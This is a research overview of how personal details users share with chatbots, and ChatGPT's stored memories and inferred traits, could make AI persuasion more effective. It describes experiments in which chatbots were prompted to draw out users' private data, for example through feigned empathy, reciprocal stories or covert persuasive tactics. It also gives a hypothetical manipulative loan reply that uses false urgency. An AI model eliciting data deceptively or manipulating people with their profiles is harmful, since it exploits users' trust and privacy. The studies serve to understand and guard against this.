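# How personal information disclosed in conversation affects persuasion by AI systems

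## Self-disclosure, tailoring and how persuasion is measured

People consult chatbots about illness, debt, work, relationships and politics, and they describe their own circumstances to get useful advice. Sharing personal information like this is called self-disclosure. Details that make an answer more useful might also make an argument or a sales pitch more convincing. Psychologists and computer scientists test whether that happens and how large the effect is. Privacy and advertising law limits what companies may do with the details.

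Suppose a woman asks a chatbot about sleeping pills and mentions that she has lain awake over a credit card debt since her partner moved out. She has disclosed a health problem, a debt and a separation. From these the system may infer a trait she did not state, perhaps that she now pays the rent alone. The provider may store some of the facts and inferred traits as a profile of her. A month later she asks whether to take out a new loan to pay off the card, and the reply can draw on what she wrote the first time. This is tailoring, which means choosing the content or style of a message to suit what the sender knows about its recipient. She then decides whether to take the loan, and her opinion of such loans may have changed.

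Disclosing personal information to an AI system may not make the system more persuasive. The system's inferences from the information may be wrong, the stored profile may omit the detail that mattered, or the tailored argument may work no better than a standard one. Evidence that people disclose a great deal to chatbots therefore does not show that the disclosures change what they later believe.

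Tailoring is much older than chatbots, and much of its vocabulary comes from health communication. *Understanding tailoring in communicating about health* (2008) uses the word for any method of individualizing a message that is expected to increase its effect, and names three strategies: personalization, feedback and content matching. Many later papers call the whole practice personalization, which causes some confusion. *Clarifying the Concepts of Personalization and Tailoring of eHealth Technologies* explains that some researchers use the word only for signals of relevance, such as the recipient's name or a line saying the information is specially for them. Others use it for relevant content, such as giving the arguments for eating fruit only to people who have said they eat none. A message can signal relevance without having relevant content. In politics and advertising, the usual term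 is microtargeting, which means tailoring messages to individuals or small groups by their recorded attributes. A generic message, by contrast, is one written without information about the particular recipient.

### How personal details reach a reply

A language model is a program trained on a very large amount of text to generate new text. A chatbot such as ChatGPT combines models with a chat interface, web access and other software (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026, *International AI Safety Report 2026*). The software around the model, more than the model itself, determines which personal details are available for a given reply.

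Those details normally reach the model as text. A prompt is the input that a model processes to produce its output, and the context window is all the text it can draw on while doing so, including the text it is generating. Anthropic's *Understanding the context window* compares the window to a working memory, separate from the training data. At each turn of a conversation, the software supplies the earlier exchange along with the user's new message. If the woman mentioned her debt in her first message, those words are still in the input when the model generates its tenth reply, even if nobody has built a profile of her. The developer can also place a system prompt before the conversation, with instructions and background that the user does not usually see. It may contain facts about her, a goal such as recommending one lender's loans, or both.

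So a model can have information about its user in three ways, and the differences between them matter for almost everything that follows.

The simplest source of personal information is the current conversation. Whatever the user types is in the context window, including remarks made in passing or for some other purpose.

Memory is information that the provider keeps from earlier conversations and supplies to the model in later ones, often as a summary in the system prompt. In *Tailored to you*, for example, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) recruited 992 people to discuss relationship advice with a chatbot on five consecutive days. For one randomly chosen group, software summarized all the sessions so far at the end of each day and added the summary to the next day's system prompt. For another group, the chatbot retained nothing between sessions.

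Outside data comes from sources other than conversation with the chatbot. A third group in the same experiment had a chatbot whose system prompt described them, based on their answers to a long questionnaire about their lives and personalities. A model turned the answers into prose, so a score of four out of five on one item might become "often stays on task". Commercial products also use outside data. OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT* lists files and connected apps such as Gmail alongside past chats and saved memories. Google's test feature, Personal Intelligence, links its Gemini chatbot to a user's Gmail, Photos, Search and YouTube. A company may well present all of this to customers simply as "memory" or "personalization".

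Most experiments on tailored persuasion use personal information from outside the conversation, usually from a short survey that participants fill in minutes beforehand. A survey gives the experimenter the same facts about everybody, which can then easily be given to the model for some participants and withheld for others. In one part of their study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) added each participant's initial opinion, and a written explanation of it, to the prompt. Other versions used nine further items, including age, gender and party affiliation. Such survey answers are very different from what a person might disclose during a month of conversations about a failing marriage. *The Promise of Generative AI for Personalized Persuasion* (Teeny and Matz, 2026) treats the source and type of personal information as one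 of the main features for classifying studies in this field. In an interview for Kellogg Insight's *Is AI Mastering the Art of Persuasion?* (2026), Teeny describes chat histories as a new source, because people often write to a chatbot as they would to a confidant.

### Persuasion and manipulation

Bengio and colleagues define persuasion broadly, as using communication to change someone's beliefs. Their definition includes emotional appeals and appeals to authority as well as rational argument, but excludes force. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) treat manipulation as a harmful subset of persuasion that gets around a person's capacity to reason by misrepresenting the facts or exploiting biases. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) makes a similar distinction between reasons that a person can consciously evaluate and influence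 that exploits vulnerabilities in how people judge. A workable definition of manipulation is influencing people by deceiving them or exploiting their weaknesses instead of giving them reasons they can assess.

But the boundary is disputed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) sorts most accounts into those that define manipulation as bypassing reason, as trickery or as pressure. One influential account, by Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum, defines manipulation as hidden influence, which people do not notice and could not easily notice. This definition fits tailoring from a stored profile fairly well, because users can seldom tell which remembered detail shaped a sentence. But it does not easily explain guilt trips and nagging, which most people consider manipulative even though the targets can see them. If that objection is right,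 telling users that a reply draws on their profile would make it less covert, but the reply could still be manipulative.

Tailoring can inform people or manipulate them. Two replies to the woman with the credit card debt could draw on the same disclosures in different ways. One could use the size of her debt to work out whether the new loan would cost her less over its full term. The other could remind her how badly she has been sleeping and falsely claim that the offer ends tonight.

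The first kind of reply is what doctors and teachers have long wanted from tailoring. *A randomised trial assessing the acceptability and effectiveness*, a study of health advice in general practice, contrasts a general warning about alcohol in pregnancy with feedback that compares a patient's own drinking with a recommended safe level. The feedback contains less that is irrelevant to her. A tutor who has seen which step of long division a pupil gets wrong can likewise skip the other steps. But persuasion towards better health or learning may still use manipulative means, as *The Ethics of Generative AI* (2025) points out. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues separate harm in the process from harm in the outcome. On their view, the first is present whenever someone subverts another person's reasoning, while the second depends on whether the attempt succeeds and leaves the person worse off.

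### How researchers measure a persuasive effect

Experimenters usually ask people how much they agree with a statement, have them read a message or talk to a chatbot, and then ask again. Hackenburg and colleagues used statements about British politics, a scale from 0 to 100, and a conversation of two to ten turns.

A person's answer can change even if the conversation didn't persuade them. People give slightly different answers when they see a question twice, and some guess what the researcher hopes to find. A control group answers the same questions without having the persuasive conversation, which shows how much answers would have changed anyway. Researchers must assign people to the two groups at random. This makes the groups alike on average in age, politics and even traits nobody thought to measure, so a later difference too large to be luck must come from the conversation. The persuasive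 effect is the average answer in the group that had the conversation minus the average answer in the control group.

Researchers report the persuasive effect in percentage points on the 0–100 scale, which are easy to confuse with percentages. If one method moves people by 8 points and another by 10, the second is 2 points, or 25%, more persuasive. An average also doesn't show how the effect is distributed. An average effect of 5 points could mean that everyone shifted by 5, or that one person in ten shifted by 50 and the rest not at all.

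Estimates vary by chance from sample to sample, so a careful study gives a confidence interval around its estimate. If researchers repeated the experiment many times and calculated a 95% interval each time, about 95% of those intervals would contain the true effect. When an interval includes zero, the data are compatible with no effect, but also with the other values in the interval, so a wide interval around zero doesn't prove that there was no effect.

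The choice of outcome measure also matters. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) distinguishes how persuasive readers find a message from how much their attitudes change, since a person can admire an argument and keep her opinion. In their experiments on manipulation, Akbulut and colleagues also measured behaviour by asking participants to sign a petition or to give up part of their payment for a cause, an investment or a health supplement. None of these outcomes alone shows whether the influence was fair. Akbulut and colleagues therefore call their measure "persuasive efficacy", and they count manipulative tactics in the chatbot's replies separately.

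### Two comparison groups

Testing whether AI persuades people requires a different comparison from testing whether tailoring makes it more persuasive. In a hypothetical study, researchers ask 3,000 people how much they agree that their city should charge drivers to enter the centre, then randomly assign them to three groups of 1,000. The first group has no persuasive conversation. The second talks to a chatbot that argues for the charge and has no information about them beyond what they type. The third talks to the same chatbot, but its prompt includes a profile of the participant.

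| Group | Average agreement afterwards | Difference from the control group |
|---|---|---|
| No persuasive conversation (control) | 50 | – |
| Generic chatbot | 58 | 8 points |
| Tailored chatbot | 59 | 9 points |

The tailored chatbot's persuasive effect is 9 points, which is its score of 59 minus the control group's 50. The best generic message had an effect of 8 points without using the profile, so the tailoring gain, which is the difference between the two effects, is 1 point. A study that compared only the tailored chatbot with the control group would correctly report the 9-point effect, but a careless reader would credit all of it to the profile.

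If individual answers vary with a standard deviation of 25 points, which is plausible on such a scale, the 95% interval runs from about 6.8 to 11.2 for the 9-point effect and from about −1.2 to 3.2 for the 1-point gain. The data from these 3,000 people therefore show that the chatbot persuades, but not whether the profile increased its effect, made no difference or slightly reduced it. The study would need roughly 4,800 people in each group for the interval around a 1-point estimate to exclude zero, or fewer if researchers adjusted for each person's starting opinion.

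Studies use different baselines. Hackenburg and colleagues compared persuasive conversations with a control group that had none, and also compared personalized conversations with unpersonalized ones. In the study by Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, the control group read cards that favoured one side, so the results show what a chatbot adds to one-sided reading material. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026), a study of donation appeals, used both generic messages and messages personalized for someone else. A mismatched message may put people off. If a group given mismatched messages in the example had finished at 56, the tailored chatbot would have beaten it by 3 points, but the generic version by only 1.

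Few studies isolate the gain from tailoring. *The State of Digital Interventions for Demand Generation*, a review of health campaigns in poorer countries, describes text-message trials with control, generic and tailored groups, but says that very few studies have tried to assess what the tailoring itself added. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that most experiments with language models have used generic messages, mostly in one-off settings such as rating a single text.

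In live conversation, unlike in written messages, even a generic chatbot with no profile of the participant can tailor its arguments. A participant may mention within two minutes that she drives to work because her father is ill, and the model can use that in its next reply. Both groups then receive some tailoring, and the comparison measures only what the profile adds. Memory is easier to isolate because experimenters can switch it off between sessions. Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues did this, though they were studying closeness, disclosure and reliance on advice more than persuasion towards a fixed position. Experimenters can't switch off access to the current conversation, because a chatbot that couldn't see what the user had just typed could hardly converse. They can compare a conversation with a written message, but the two also differ in length, number of arguments and how much attention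 they demand.

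## How chatbots draw out personal information

The woman in the earlier example mentioned her debt and her separation while asking about sleeping pills, though the chatbot had not asked about either. She probably mentioned them because advice about sleeplessness is of little use unless it accounts for what keeps a person awake.

Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *"It's a Fair Game", or Is It?*, interviewed 19 ChatGPT users about how they decided what to disclose. Their willingness to disclose depended mainly on how capable they thought the system was. The benefit of disclosing is concrete, such as an explanation of one's test results, while the risk is abstract and hard to reason about. Two users said "You can't have it both ways" about getting help and keeping their privacy. Almost all of the users took some precaution, but most did not know that they could stop ChatGPT from using their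 conversations as training data.

People also hold back from one another for fear of being judged, and a chatbot doesn't seem to judge. Participants in *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026), an interview study about chatbots and mental health, often told chatbots things they would not tell another person. Their sense of privacy was partly mistaken, because the confidentiality rules that bind licensed clinicians do not cover chatbots. If people disclose more because they don't feel judged, they might tell a more human-like chatbot less. Consistent with this, *Tell Me About Yourself* (Xiao, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) cites a study by Sannon and colleagues in which people were less likely to tell a personified chatbot about financial or health stress.

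Chatbots can also encourage disclosure through what psychologists call reciprocity, the tendency to answer a confidence with one of your own. In the first experiment of *Intimate Exchanges*, Moon (2000) found that people were more likely to reveal intimate information to a computer that had "disclosed" something first. The order of the questions also mattered. *Dynamic In-Group Persona Generation for Enhancing Human-AI Rapport* (2026) reviews later work in which chatbots had a similar effect, though the benefits depended on whether the chatbot's disclosure was relevant and seemed appropriate.

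In *From Small Talk to Rapport* (2026), a robot talked about its supposed past conversations with other people, and the results were the opposite of what earlier research on reciprocity had suggested. Participants may not have seen the robot's remarks as genuine sharing.

Another explanation is that disclosure builds over time. Social penetration theory (Irwin Altman and Dalmas Taylor, 1973) holds that relationships grow closer as people disclose more in breadth (the range of topics, and the detail and time they give to each) and in depth (how intimate the information is). Akbulut and colleagues drew on this theory in their five-day study of relationship advice, partly to see whether a chatbot's memory changes what people share. Moon's result on the order of questions fits the theory. In some of the 200 ChatGPT conversations that Zhang, Yao and colleagues read alongside their interviews,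 users revealed more and more sensitive information as ChatGPT asked for it, which also fits the theory.

### What people disclose in ordinary use

Researchers can observe ordinary behaviour in saved records of real conversations. *Trust No Bot* (Mireshghallah, Antoniak and colleagues, 2024) examined a sample of 5,000 English conversations from WildChat, a collection of a million conversations from people who received free access to OpenAI's models in return for sharing what they wrote. Software detected some kind of identifying information in over 70% of queries. Almost 15% touched on another sensitive topic, such as drug use or sexual preferences.

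The 70% figure is a poor measure of self-disclosure. Many of the detected names came from stories users had asked the model to write, and the software sometimes mistook computer code for web addresses. People may also have chosen the free service for requests they did not want linked to their own accounts.

More recent studies use complete ChatGPT histories that people download and donate. Donors wrote most of these messages before hearing of the research, so they had less reason to censor themselves, although people with a great deal to hide may never have volunteered. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) found personal data in 35% of conversations and 22% of turns (one user message and its reply) in histories from 300 people in the United States and four European countries. *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (Zaman and Garimella,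 2026) found it in 34.5% of 1.24 million messages from users in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. Both studies used language models to label the messages, and their categories differed, so the gap between 22% and 34.5% may have little to do with the countries.

In Zaman and Garimella's data, about a quarter of the messages with personal information concerned work or education. Another 19% concerned lifestyle and habits, 12% mood and personality, 11% location and 6% money. Only 1.5% expressed political views, 1.5% gave an age and 0.3% a gender. Experimenters usually supply the system with survey answers similar to these last three items. A system with only the conversations would have plenty of material about a typical user's job and moods but would usually have to infer her politics.

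Health disclosures are harder to count. Health made up about 4% of the messages that Zaman and Garimella flagged, or 5% with mental health included. In *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, the newest of these studies, Zaman and Hoque (2026) found personal health information in 21.31% of 179,057 conversations from the same pool of donors. The two figures are compatible because Zaman and Hoque counted a conversation if any one of its messages contained health information, and they included diet, exercise and sleep. They rated 3.62% as posing a high or extreme privacy risk, for example because the user named a stigmatized condition or a precise location.

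People report sharing less personal information than the logs contain. *PrivacySIM* (2026) draws on a survey in which 277 chatbot users rated how often they shared various kinds of data. They reported sharing infrequently overall, with work and education among the common topics and religion and politics among the rare ones. The ranking is similar in the logs. People may report less because they don't think of passing details, such as mentioning night shifts while asking for a recipe, as sharing personal data.

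People often give chatbots personal information because a task requires it, such as a work history for a covering letter. Karnam and colleagues found personal data in more than half of conversations about job searches and email drafting, roughly the same share as in conversations about health. Disclosure also varied with the role people gave the chatbot, with personal data appearing in over 35% of turns in which they treated ChatGPT as a companion, compared with 18–20% when they used it as an adviser or assistant.

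Karnam and colleagues also found that users disclosed more when ChatGPT used human-like language (in 26% of turns, compared with 20% otherwise). But the disclosure may have prompted the language, since a user who describes a bereavement is likely to receive a sympathetic reply. Personal data also appeared in about 60% of conversations in which users followed ChatGPT's suggestions, compared with about 40% of those in which they did not. Some of this difference comes from how the researchers defined following a suggestion, which included giving ChatGPT information it requested.

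It is unclear whether people open up to chatbots gradually, as Altman and Taylor's theory implies. The share of Karnam and colleagues' participants who disclosed something rose from 60–70% early in the data to over 90% after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. Heavier use could explain part of the rise, since people who send more messages have more chances to disclose something. Zaman and Garimella found little sign that disclosure accelerated over each person's history. The median user first disclosed something 14% of the way through, and the first half of a history contained on average 52.2% of its disclosures. They counted disclosures without rating their intimacy, so people may still have moved on to more private matters.

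### A trial of chatbots that ask for personal data

Users choose what to discuss and when, so it is hard to tell from logs whether a chatbot's behaviour leads people to disclose more. Experimenters can find out by assigning chatbots to people at random. Xiao and colleagues asked about 600 gamers mostly open-ended questions about two game trailers, half through an ordinary web survey and half through a chatbot that could ask follow-up questions. The gamers gave the chatbot more informative and specific answers, though opinions about game trailers are not sensitive information.

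In *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information*, Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues (2025) tested how chatbots could draw out personal data. They recruited 600 people through Prolific, a website that supplies paid research participants, and excluded 98, mostly for inattention or for barely using the chatbot. The remaining 502 had each talked to one of 12 chatbots, which paired each of four strategies with each of three openly available language models. Participants could discuss whatever they liked. They learned the purpose of the study only afterwards, when they could withdraw their data.

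The strategies differed only in the system prompt:

| Strategy | What the chatbot did | Personal data collected | How participants saw it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | Conversed normally, with no instruction to collect data | Least, mostly close to none | Low risk |
| Direct | Asked openly for personal details | Most | Riskier and less trustworthy than the benign version |
| Benefit-offering | Helped with the request, then asked | Most, with no significant difference from the direct version | Riskier and less trustworthy than the benign version |
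| Reciprocal | Also responded with empathy and told short stories of other people's experiences | More than the benign version, less than the other two | No significant difference in trust from the benign version |

Software counted the personal details in each conversation, across 103 categories. A researcher who coded 60 of the conversations by hand largely agreed with the software's results. Participants revealed their age, hobbies and country most often, and their health conditions and income less often.

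Zhan and colleagues expected the benefit-offering chatbots to collect the most data, on the theory that people trade privacy for usefulness. These chatbots collected no more than the direct ones, possibly because the two behaved alike. In 54.1% of cases, the direct chatbots also helped with the user's request before asking for data, although nobody had told them to.

The three data-seeking strategies asked for personal details about equally often, so asking less does not explain why participants viewed the reciprocal chatbots more favorably. The reciprocal chatbots' questions followed more naturally from the conversation. One participant who wanted advice about changing jobs complained that a benefit-offering chatbot had asked for a name and age instead of asking about skills. A rule against needless data collection would exclude questions like those about name and age. Participants expressed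 discomfort in 33.6% of conversations with the direct chatbots and 19% of those with the benefit-offering ones, but in none with the reciprocal ones. A few participants did find the reciprocal chatbots' stories inauthentic, and one told the chatbot that it was "just an AI" and didn't need the information.

A plain form drew out less personal information than the most successful chatbots. Zhan and colleagues later recruited 50 more people and offered them a more personalized chat if they first filled in optional details such as age, city and income. Only 12 of them (24%) disclosed anything, compared with 97.5% of the people who had talked to benefit-offering chatbots and 93% of those who had talked to reciprocal ones. The kind of information differed too. Asked on the form for any other useful information, one person wrote "I like country music". A participant who wanted honeymoon advice told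 a reciprocal chatbot that the couple had met at 16 and that the participant's mother still opposed the marriage.

The gap of about 70 points overstates the effect of conversation alone. The form had a button for continuing without giving any data, while the chatbots had no equally explicit way to decline. The researchers also recruited the form group separately instead of assigning people at random to a form or a chatbot. The difference between the benign and data-seeking chatbots is more reliable because the researchers randomly assigned participants to one or the other.

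### More answers or truer answers

Some participants protected themselves by lying. One told a direct chatbot a name and added that it was "fictitious for safety reasons". In the survey afterwards, people who had talked to the direct or benefit-offering chatbots were significantly more likely to report giving false or incomplete information than people who had talked to the reciprocal or benign ones.

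Zhan and colleagues compared a sample of these reports with the demographic details Prolific held. They were able to check 41 participants who said they had given false data, and confirmed that 40 had done so. Of those 40, 16 had talked to a direct chatbot, 17 to a benefit-offering one, 4 to a reciprocal one and 3 to a benign one. The benign count means little because that chatbot rarely asked for personal information, so people had few occasions to lie. The other three asked about equally often, so the lower count for the reciprocal chatbot is more informative. The researchers drew this sample from people who had admitted to giving false data, so it does not show what proportion of all answers were false.

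The paper describes reciprocity as the most effective strategy. Another strategy collected more data, so the description fits only if truthful answers and low suspicion also count. Suppose a direct chatbot obtains 20 details from a user, 6 of them false, while a reciprocal one obtains 12, 1 of them false. The direct chatbot has more true details (14 against 11), but nothing shows which 6 are false, and an argument that relies on any of them is based on a mistake about the user. An advertiser choosing among thousands of people may tolerate such errors, because a badly chosen advertisement costs little. In a conversation with one person about her debts, a wrong figure for her income could undermine the whole argument.

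Studies of small models may understate how much personal information a chatbot can obtain. Zhan and colleagues used two sizes of Llama 3 and a small model from the company Mistral, all released by 2024 and far weaker than current systems. The largest model collected significantly more information than the other two. Participants did not find it riskier or less trustworthy, although they did think it asked for too much. The Mistral model tended to stop asking after the first few exchanges. *Power of Words* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2025) later tested chatbots that sought information covertly, using models that included GPT-4o. Chatbots that used persuasive tactics obtained a specific piece of private information about three times as often as those that did not, and users rated them as more empathetic and trustworthy. The size of that effect is uncertain because the 84 participants were spread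 over several models and tasks.

The setting also limits the results of Zhan and colleagues. Their participants earned about $4 for one session of about 20 minutes on a university's website, and may have trusted the chatbot because they trusted the researchers. Many probably had no pressing problem to solve, which might explain why the benign chatbots drew out almost no personal information, while between a fifth and a third of the messages in the donated histories contain some.

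The researchers also did not test whether a chatbot could use what it had learned to change a participant's mind or sell anything. Moon came closer in 2000, finding in her second experiment that exchanging intimate information with a computer affected how consumers behaved in later interactions. If the exchange itself makes people more receptive, a chatbot could gain influence from a disclosure without using the information disclosed, and an experiment that only adds a profile to the prompt would miss the effect.

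## How a conversation becomes a stored profile

A teacher asks a chatbot to help her with a household budget. "My divorce came through in March, so it's one salary now," she writes. "I'm sleeping badly and can't face anything complicated." The chatbot can answer her without storing any of this, because her words are already in the context window. But for them to affect a reply in a later conversation, software must pick out the details worth keeping, record them, find them again and add them to the new prompt. Each step can lose details or add ones she didn't give.

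### From a message to a memory entry

The process starts when a model extracts facts about the user from the conversation. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026) includes a prompt that instructs a model to find as many personal attributes as possible in the user's own messages, and to give each one a reason and a confidence score from 0 to 1. Attributes that the user stated or made very clear score at least 0.9, clearly implied ones score between 0.6 and 0.89, and very speculative ones score below 0.3. The model extracts facts and infers traits in a single pass, so they are distinguished mainly by their scores. If the software drops the scores when it saves the list, an inference such as "lives alone" will look as reliable as a stated fact such as "is divorced".

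The same prompt limits the profile to stable, general attributes and excludes one-time statements. That makes sense for a profile meant to last, but it makes the model more likely to generalize. For example, the teacher wrote that she is sleeping badly, which the model might record as her being a poor sleeper.

| What she wrote | What a model might infer | What the software might store | What a later reply could use it for |
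|---|---|---|---|
| Her divorce came through in March | She lives alone | "User is recently divorced" | Suggesting a holiday for one |
| She has one salary | Money is tight | "User budgets on a single income" | Recommending cheaper products, or a loan |
| She is sleeping badly | She has insomnia or anxiety | "User has trouble sleeping" | Adopting a soothing tone, or mentioning a mattress |
| She can't face anything complicated | She dislikes detail | "User prefers simple explanations" | Leaving out the fees on a car lease |

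Zaman and Hoque also found temporary details recorded as lasting ones in real ChatGPT memories. ChatGPT stored questions about passing symptoms as ongoing conditions. In one example, which the researchers altered to protect the user, it recorded "a persistent dry cough."

The software can save its results as separate entries or rewrite a running summary. When the teacher returns in October to ask about leasing a car, the software may add everything it has stored to the prompt or search for what seems relevant and add only that, perhaps without the date or the reason she mentioned it. Details can also carry over from one subject to another. *AI Chatbots Are Building an ‘Algorithmic Self-Portrait’ of You* (Yildirim, 2026) gives the example of a chatbot that learns something while giving health advice and later uses it in financial advice.

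### What ChatGPT stored about 80 people

In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied what ChatGPT, a commercial system, keeps from conversations. They analysed the histories of 80 regular users, mostly in Europe and the United States, who had obtained their data under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law. At the time, ChatGPT saved memories by calling a software tool named "bio" during the conversation. The histories recorded each call, so the researchers could match every memory to the message that triggered it. They found 2,050 memories from 65 of the 80 users. The conversations that produced these memories contained 22,971 user messages, so about one in eleven messages in those conversations led to a memory.

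ChatGPT created 96% of the entries without a request from the user. The researchers detected requests by searching for words such as "remember" and "store", so they could have missed unusually worded ones. But Zaman and Hoque, who allowed for misspellings and searched in four languages, found a similar share, 95.36% of 7,051 entries from 766 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. OpenAI's documentation said that ChatGPT might save useful details without being asked. ChatGPT could therefore have saved the teacher's divorce without a request from her.

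According to Dash and colleagues, 28% of the entries contained personal data as the GDPR defines it. This is one of their less certain figures, because they used OpenAI's GPT-4o to label the entries, and its labels matched human annotators' only 74% of the time. The true share may be higher, because the GDPR covers any information relating to an identifiable person, which arguably includes everything saved in somebody's account.

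According to the same documentation, ChatGPT was trained not to remember sensitive information, such as health details, unless the user asked. Yet 7% of the entries contained special-category data, which covers health, religion, politics and similar matters that the GDPR protects more strictly. Health data was the most common kind, appearing in about 4% of all entries and in the memories of 35% of participants. Zaman and Hoque report health information in 41% of entries, but most of those entries gave only background such as age, gender or occupation, and the software rated 82% of all their entries as posing no health-privacy risk. Symptoms and stigmatized conditions made up 3.7% of their entries, close to the roughly 4% for health data among the European and American users.

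About 52% of the entries in the study by Dash and colleagues contained psychological information. One recorded that a user had been feeling lonely despite having friends and family. Few were that intimate, since nearly three-quarters of the psychological entries recorded desires, a category that included ordinary preferences and goals, while 14% recorded emotions. But a list of what a user wants could be more useful for persuasion than a record of how they felt on one occasion.

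The researchers also found that, on average, 84% of the words in a memory appeared somewhere in the user's history, compared with 47% when they looked only at the message that triggered it. They report this as 84% of memories being grounded in what users had said, but the figure measures shared wording. The history included earlier memories, so a memory that repeated an old mistake would still score well.

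In a second, more informative test, GPT-4o judged whether each entry followed from the user's history. It rated 77% as directly stated or paraphrased, 14% as logically inferred and 9% as weakly supported or unsupported. One user asked for bands like Nirvana, and ChatGPT stored "User likes Nirvana", which is probably true but goes beyond the request. Some of the unsupported entries may have come from uploaded files that GPT-4o could not see. Users with any stored entries had about 32 each, so a 9% rate would mean roughly three doubtful entries per profile.

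### ChatGPT's present memory system

OpenAI has since replaced this design, and its *Dreaming* describes how the system developed. The first version, launched in April 2024, saved memories only during a conversation and relied on "strong cues" such as an instruction to remember something. That is hard to reconcile with the finding that users had requested only 4% or 5% of entries, unless the cues included much besides instructions. In April 2025, OpenAI added a background process called dreaming, which selects information from past chats. The version introduced in June 2026 synthesizes memory from many conversations and revises it as time passes. For example, after July it changes a planned July trip to Singapore into a trip the user has taken.

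Revision of this kind could correct some stale entries, such as one that still describes a March divorce as recent the following spring. But software can't work out from dates that the teacher is sleeping well again, and she may never mention it.

ChatGPT now keeps a continually updated summary instead of a list of separate items, although some users can switch back to the list. According to OpenAI's help page, ChatGPT searches a user's history for context only when that is likely to improve the reply. It may also use remembered details to word a web search, so a profile can affect which facts and products the model finds as well as how it presents them. Users can read and correct a summary of what ChatGPT remembers, but the summary leaves some things out. The list of sources that may appear below a reply can also be incomplete.

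The percentages from the older system do not carry over to this one. A summary drawn from hundreds of chats has no single triggering message, so nobody can check it the same way. One result suggests that background processing could collect more. While developing a tool to help users avoid sensitive inferences, Dash and colleagues trained other models to imitate ChatGPT's memory extraction. They concluded that saving memories from every message, not just the minority that had triggered an entry, would reveal still more sensitive information.

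### Traits that users never state

A profile may also contain traits that the user never mentioned. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero et al., 2023) was the first broad study of how well language models infer personal attributes from text. It found that models could do this at a scale not previously possible, and that anonymizing the text did not prevent it.

In a later study, Llama 3.3, an openly available model from 2024, inferred people's country and gender from their ChatGPT histories better than it inferred their age group. Zaman and Garimella used the histories of 1,057 people who had donated them, and removed every message in which software had detected an explicit self-description. They scored the model with F1, which combines how often its guesses for a group are right with what share of the group's members it finds. A perfect score is 1. The model scored 0.86 for country, 0.76 for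 gender and 0.51 for age, compared with 0.26, 0.52 and 0.23 for always guessing the most common answer.

The first 5% of a history was usually enough for the model to infer gender and country. Age required much more of the history, with a median of 70% among the people whose age group the model eventually got right. Long histories can therefore reveal things that short ones do not, and *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026) cites other evidence that personal information emerges gradually over repeated interactions.

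The model relied heavily on stereotypes. It tended to classify people who asked technical questions as men, those who wrote fluent English as Americans, and those with contemporary interests as young. It misclassified 165 of the 360 women as men and correctly identified none of the 59 people aged 45 or over. If the teacher is 48 and asks for spreadsheet formulas, the model could easily classify her as a man in his thirties, and every message tailored to that profile would be based on the wrong gender and age. Newer models may make fewer such mistakes, but they may also reveal more about the people they profile correctly.

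Income and voting preference were also hard to infer. For 212 of the Indian participants, the scores from ChatGPT histories were 0.56 for income and 0.52 for voting preference, compared with 0.78 for education level. Messages that express political views are rare in these histories, so a political campaign using the histories might have to rely on one of the less reliable inferences.

Accuracy was higher in *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs* (2026), where a model inferred about nine attributes from each of 240 conversations. Its first guess was right 76.5% of the time, and one of its first three guesses was right 94.3% of the time. However, the conversations were synthetic, and particular attributes appeared at different rates than in an existing collection of conversations used for comparison.

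Personality is much harder to infer. In *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real World Conversations?* (2025), models predicted how people had answered a ten-item personality questionnaire. The highest correlation between any model's predictions and people's own answers was only 0.05 for "is reserved" and 0.17 for "tends to find fault with others", where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Reserve often shows in what people don't say, which leaves a model little evidence.

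People may nevertheless find such descriptions convincing. In *Evaluating Personal Information Output from Conversational Interactions in Generative AI Systems* (2026), a pilot study, chatbots never declined to describe a user's personality, and about 73% of the descriptions received high scores for accuracy. These scores may overstate accuracy, because people readily accept vague descriptions of themselves, such as horoscopes. The models' confidence generally rose with the scores, but varied widely for inferences in the middle of the range.

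### Choosing which details to use

Even an accurate profile contains far more information than a system can use in one argument. Before the system can tailor its case for a car lease to the teacher, it has to determine whether her divorce, her salary or her wish for simplicity matters to her decision.

Park, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Retrieve User History and Generate User Profiles*, studied this problem with data from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and give an award to any comment that changes their mind. The researchers had models predict which comments earned the award, using the poster's earlier Reddit posts. Their system first generates a question about the poster that is relevant to the topic. For a post about healthcare, the question might be whether the poster puts individual autonomy ahead of collective benefit. The system then retrieves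 earlier posts that help answer the question and summarizes them as a profile.

These profiles raised the larger Llama model's F1 score from 0.33 to 0.47. Profiles limited to demographic facts did worse, and for two of the three models tested they were little or no better than no profile. Posts on the same topic were not especially useful either, so searching the teacher's history for cars and money might miss the remark that would best predict her response.

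The improvement looks smaller when measured by the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen successful comment above a randomly chosen unsuccessful one, which is 50% by chance, than when measured by F1 score. The same Llama model improved only from about 65% to 68%, and GPT-4o mini got slightly worse. The three models also shared only about a quarter of their top five choices of informative earlier posts. Park and colleagues conclude that each model needs its own profiles, but the low overlap could also mean that the ratings of individual posts are mostly noise. Other Reddit users wrote the comments without these profiles, so the study tests prediction and does not show that a profile makes an argument more persuasive.

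### Persuading simulated people

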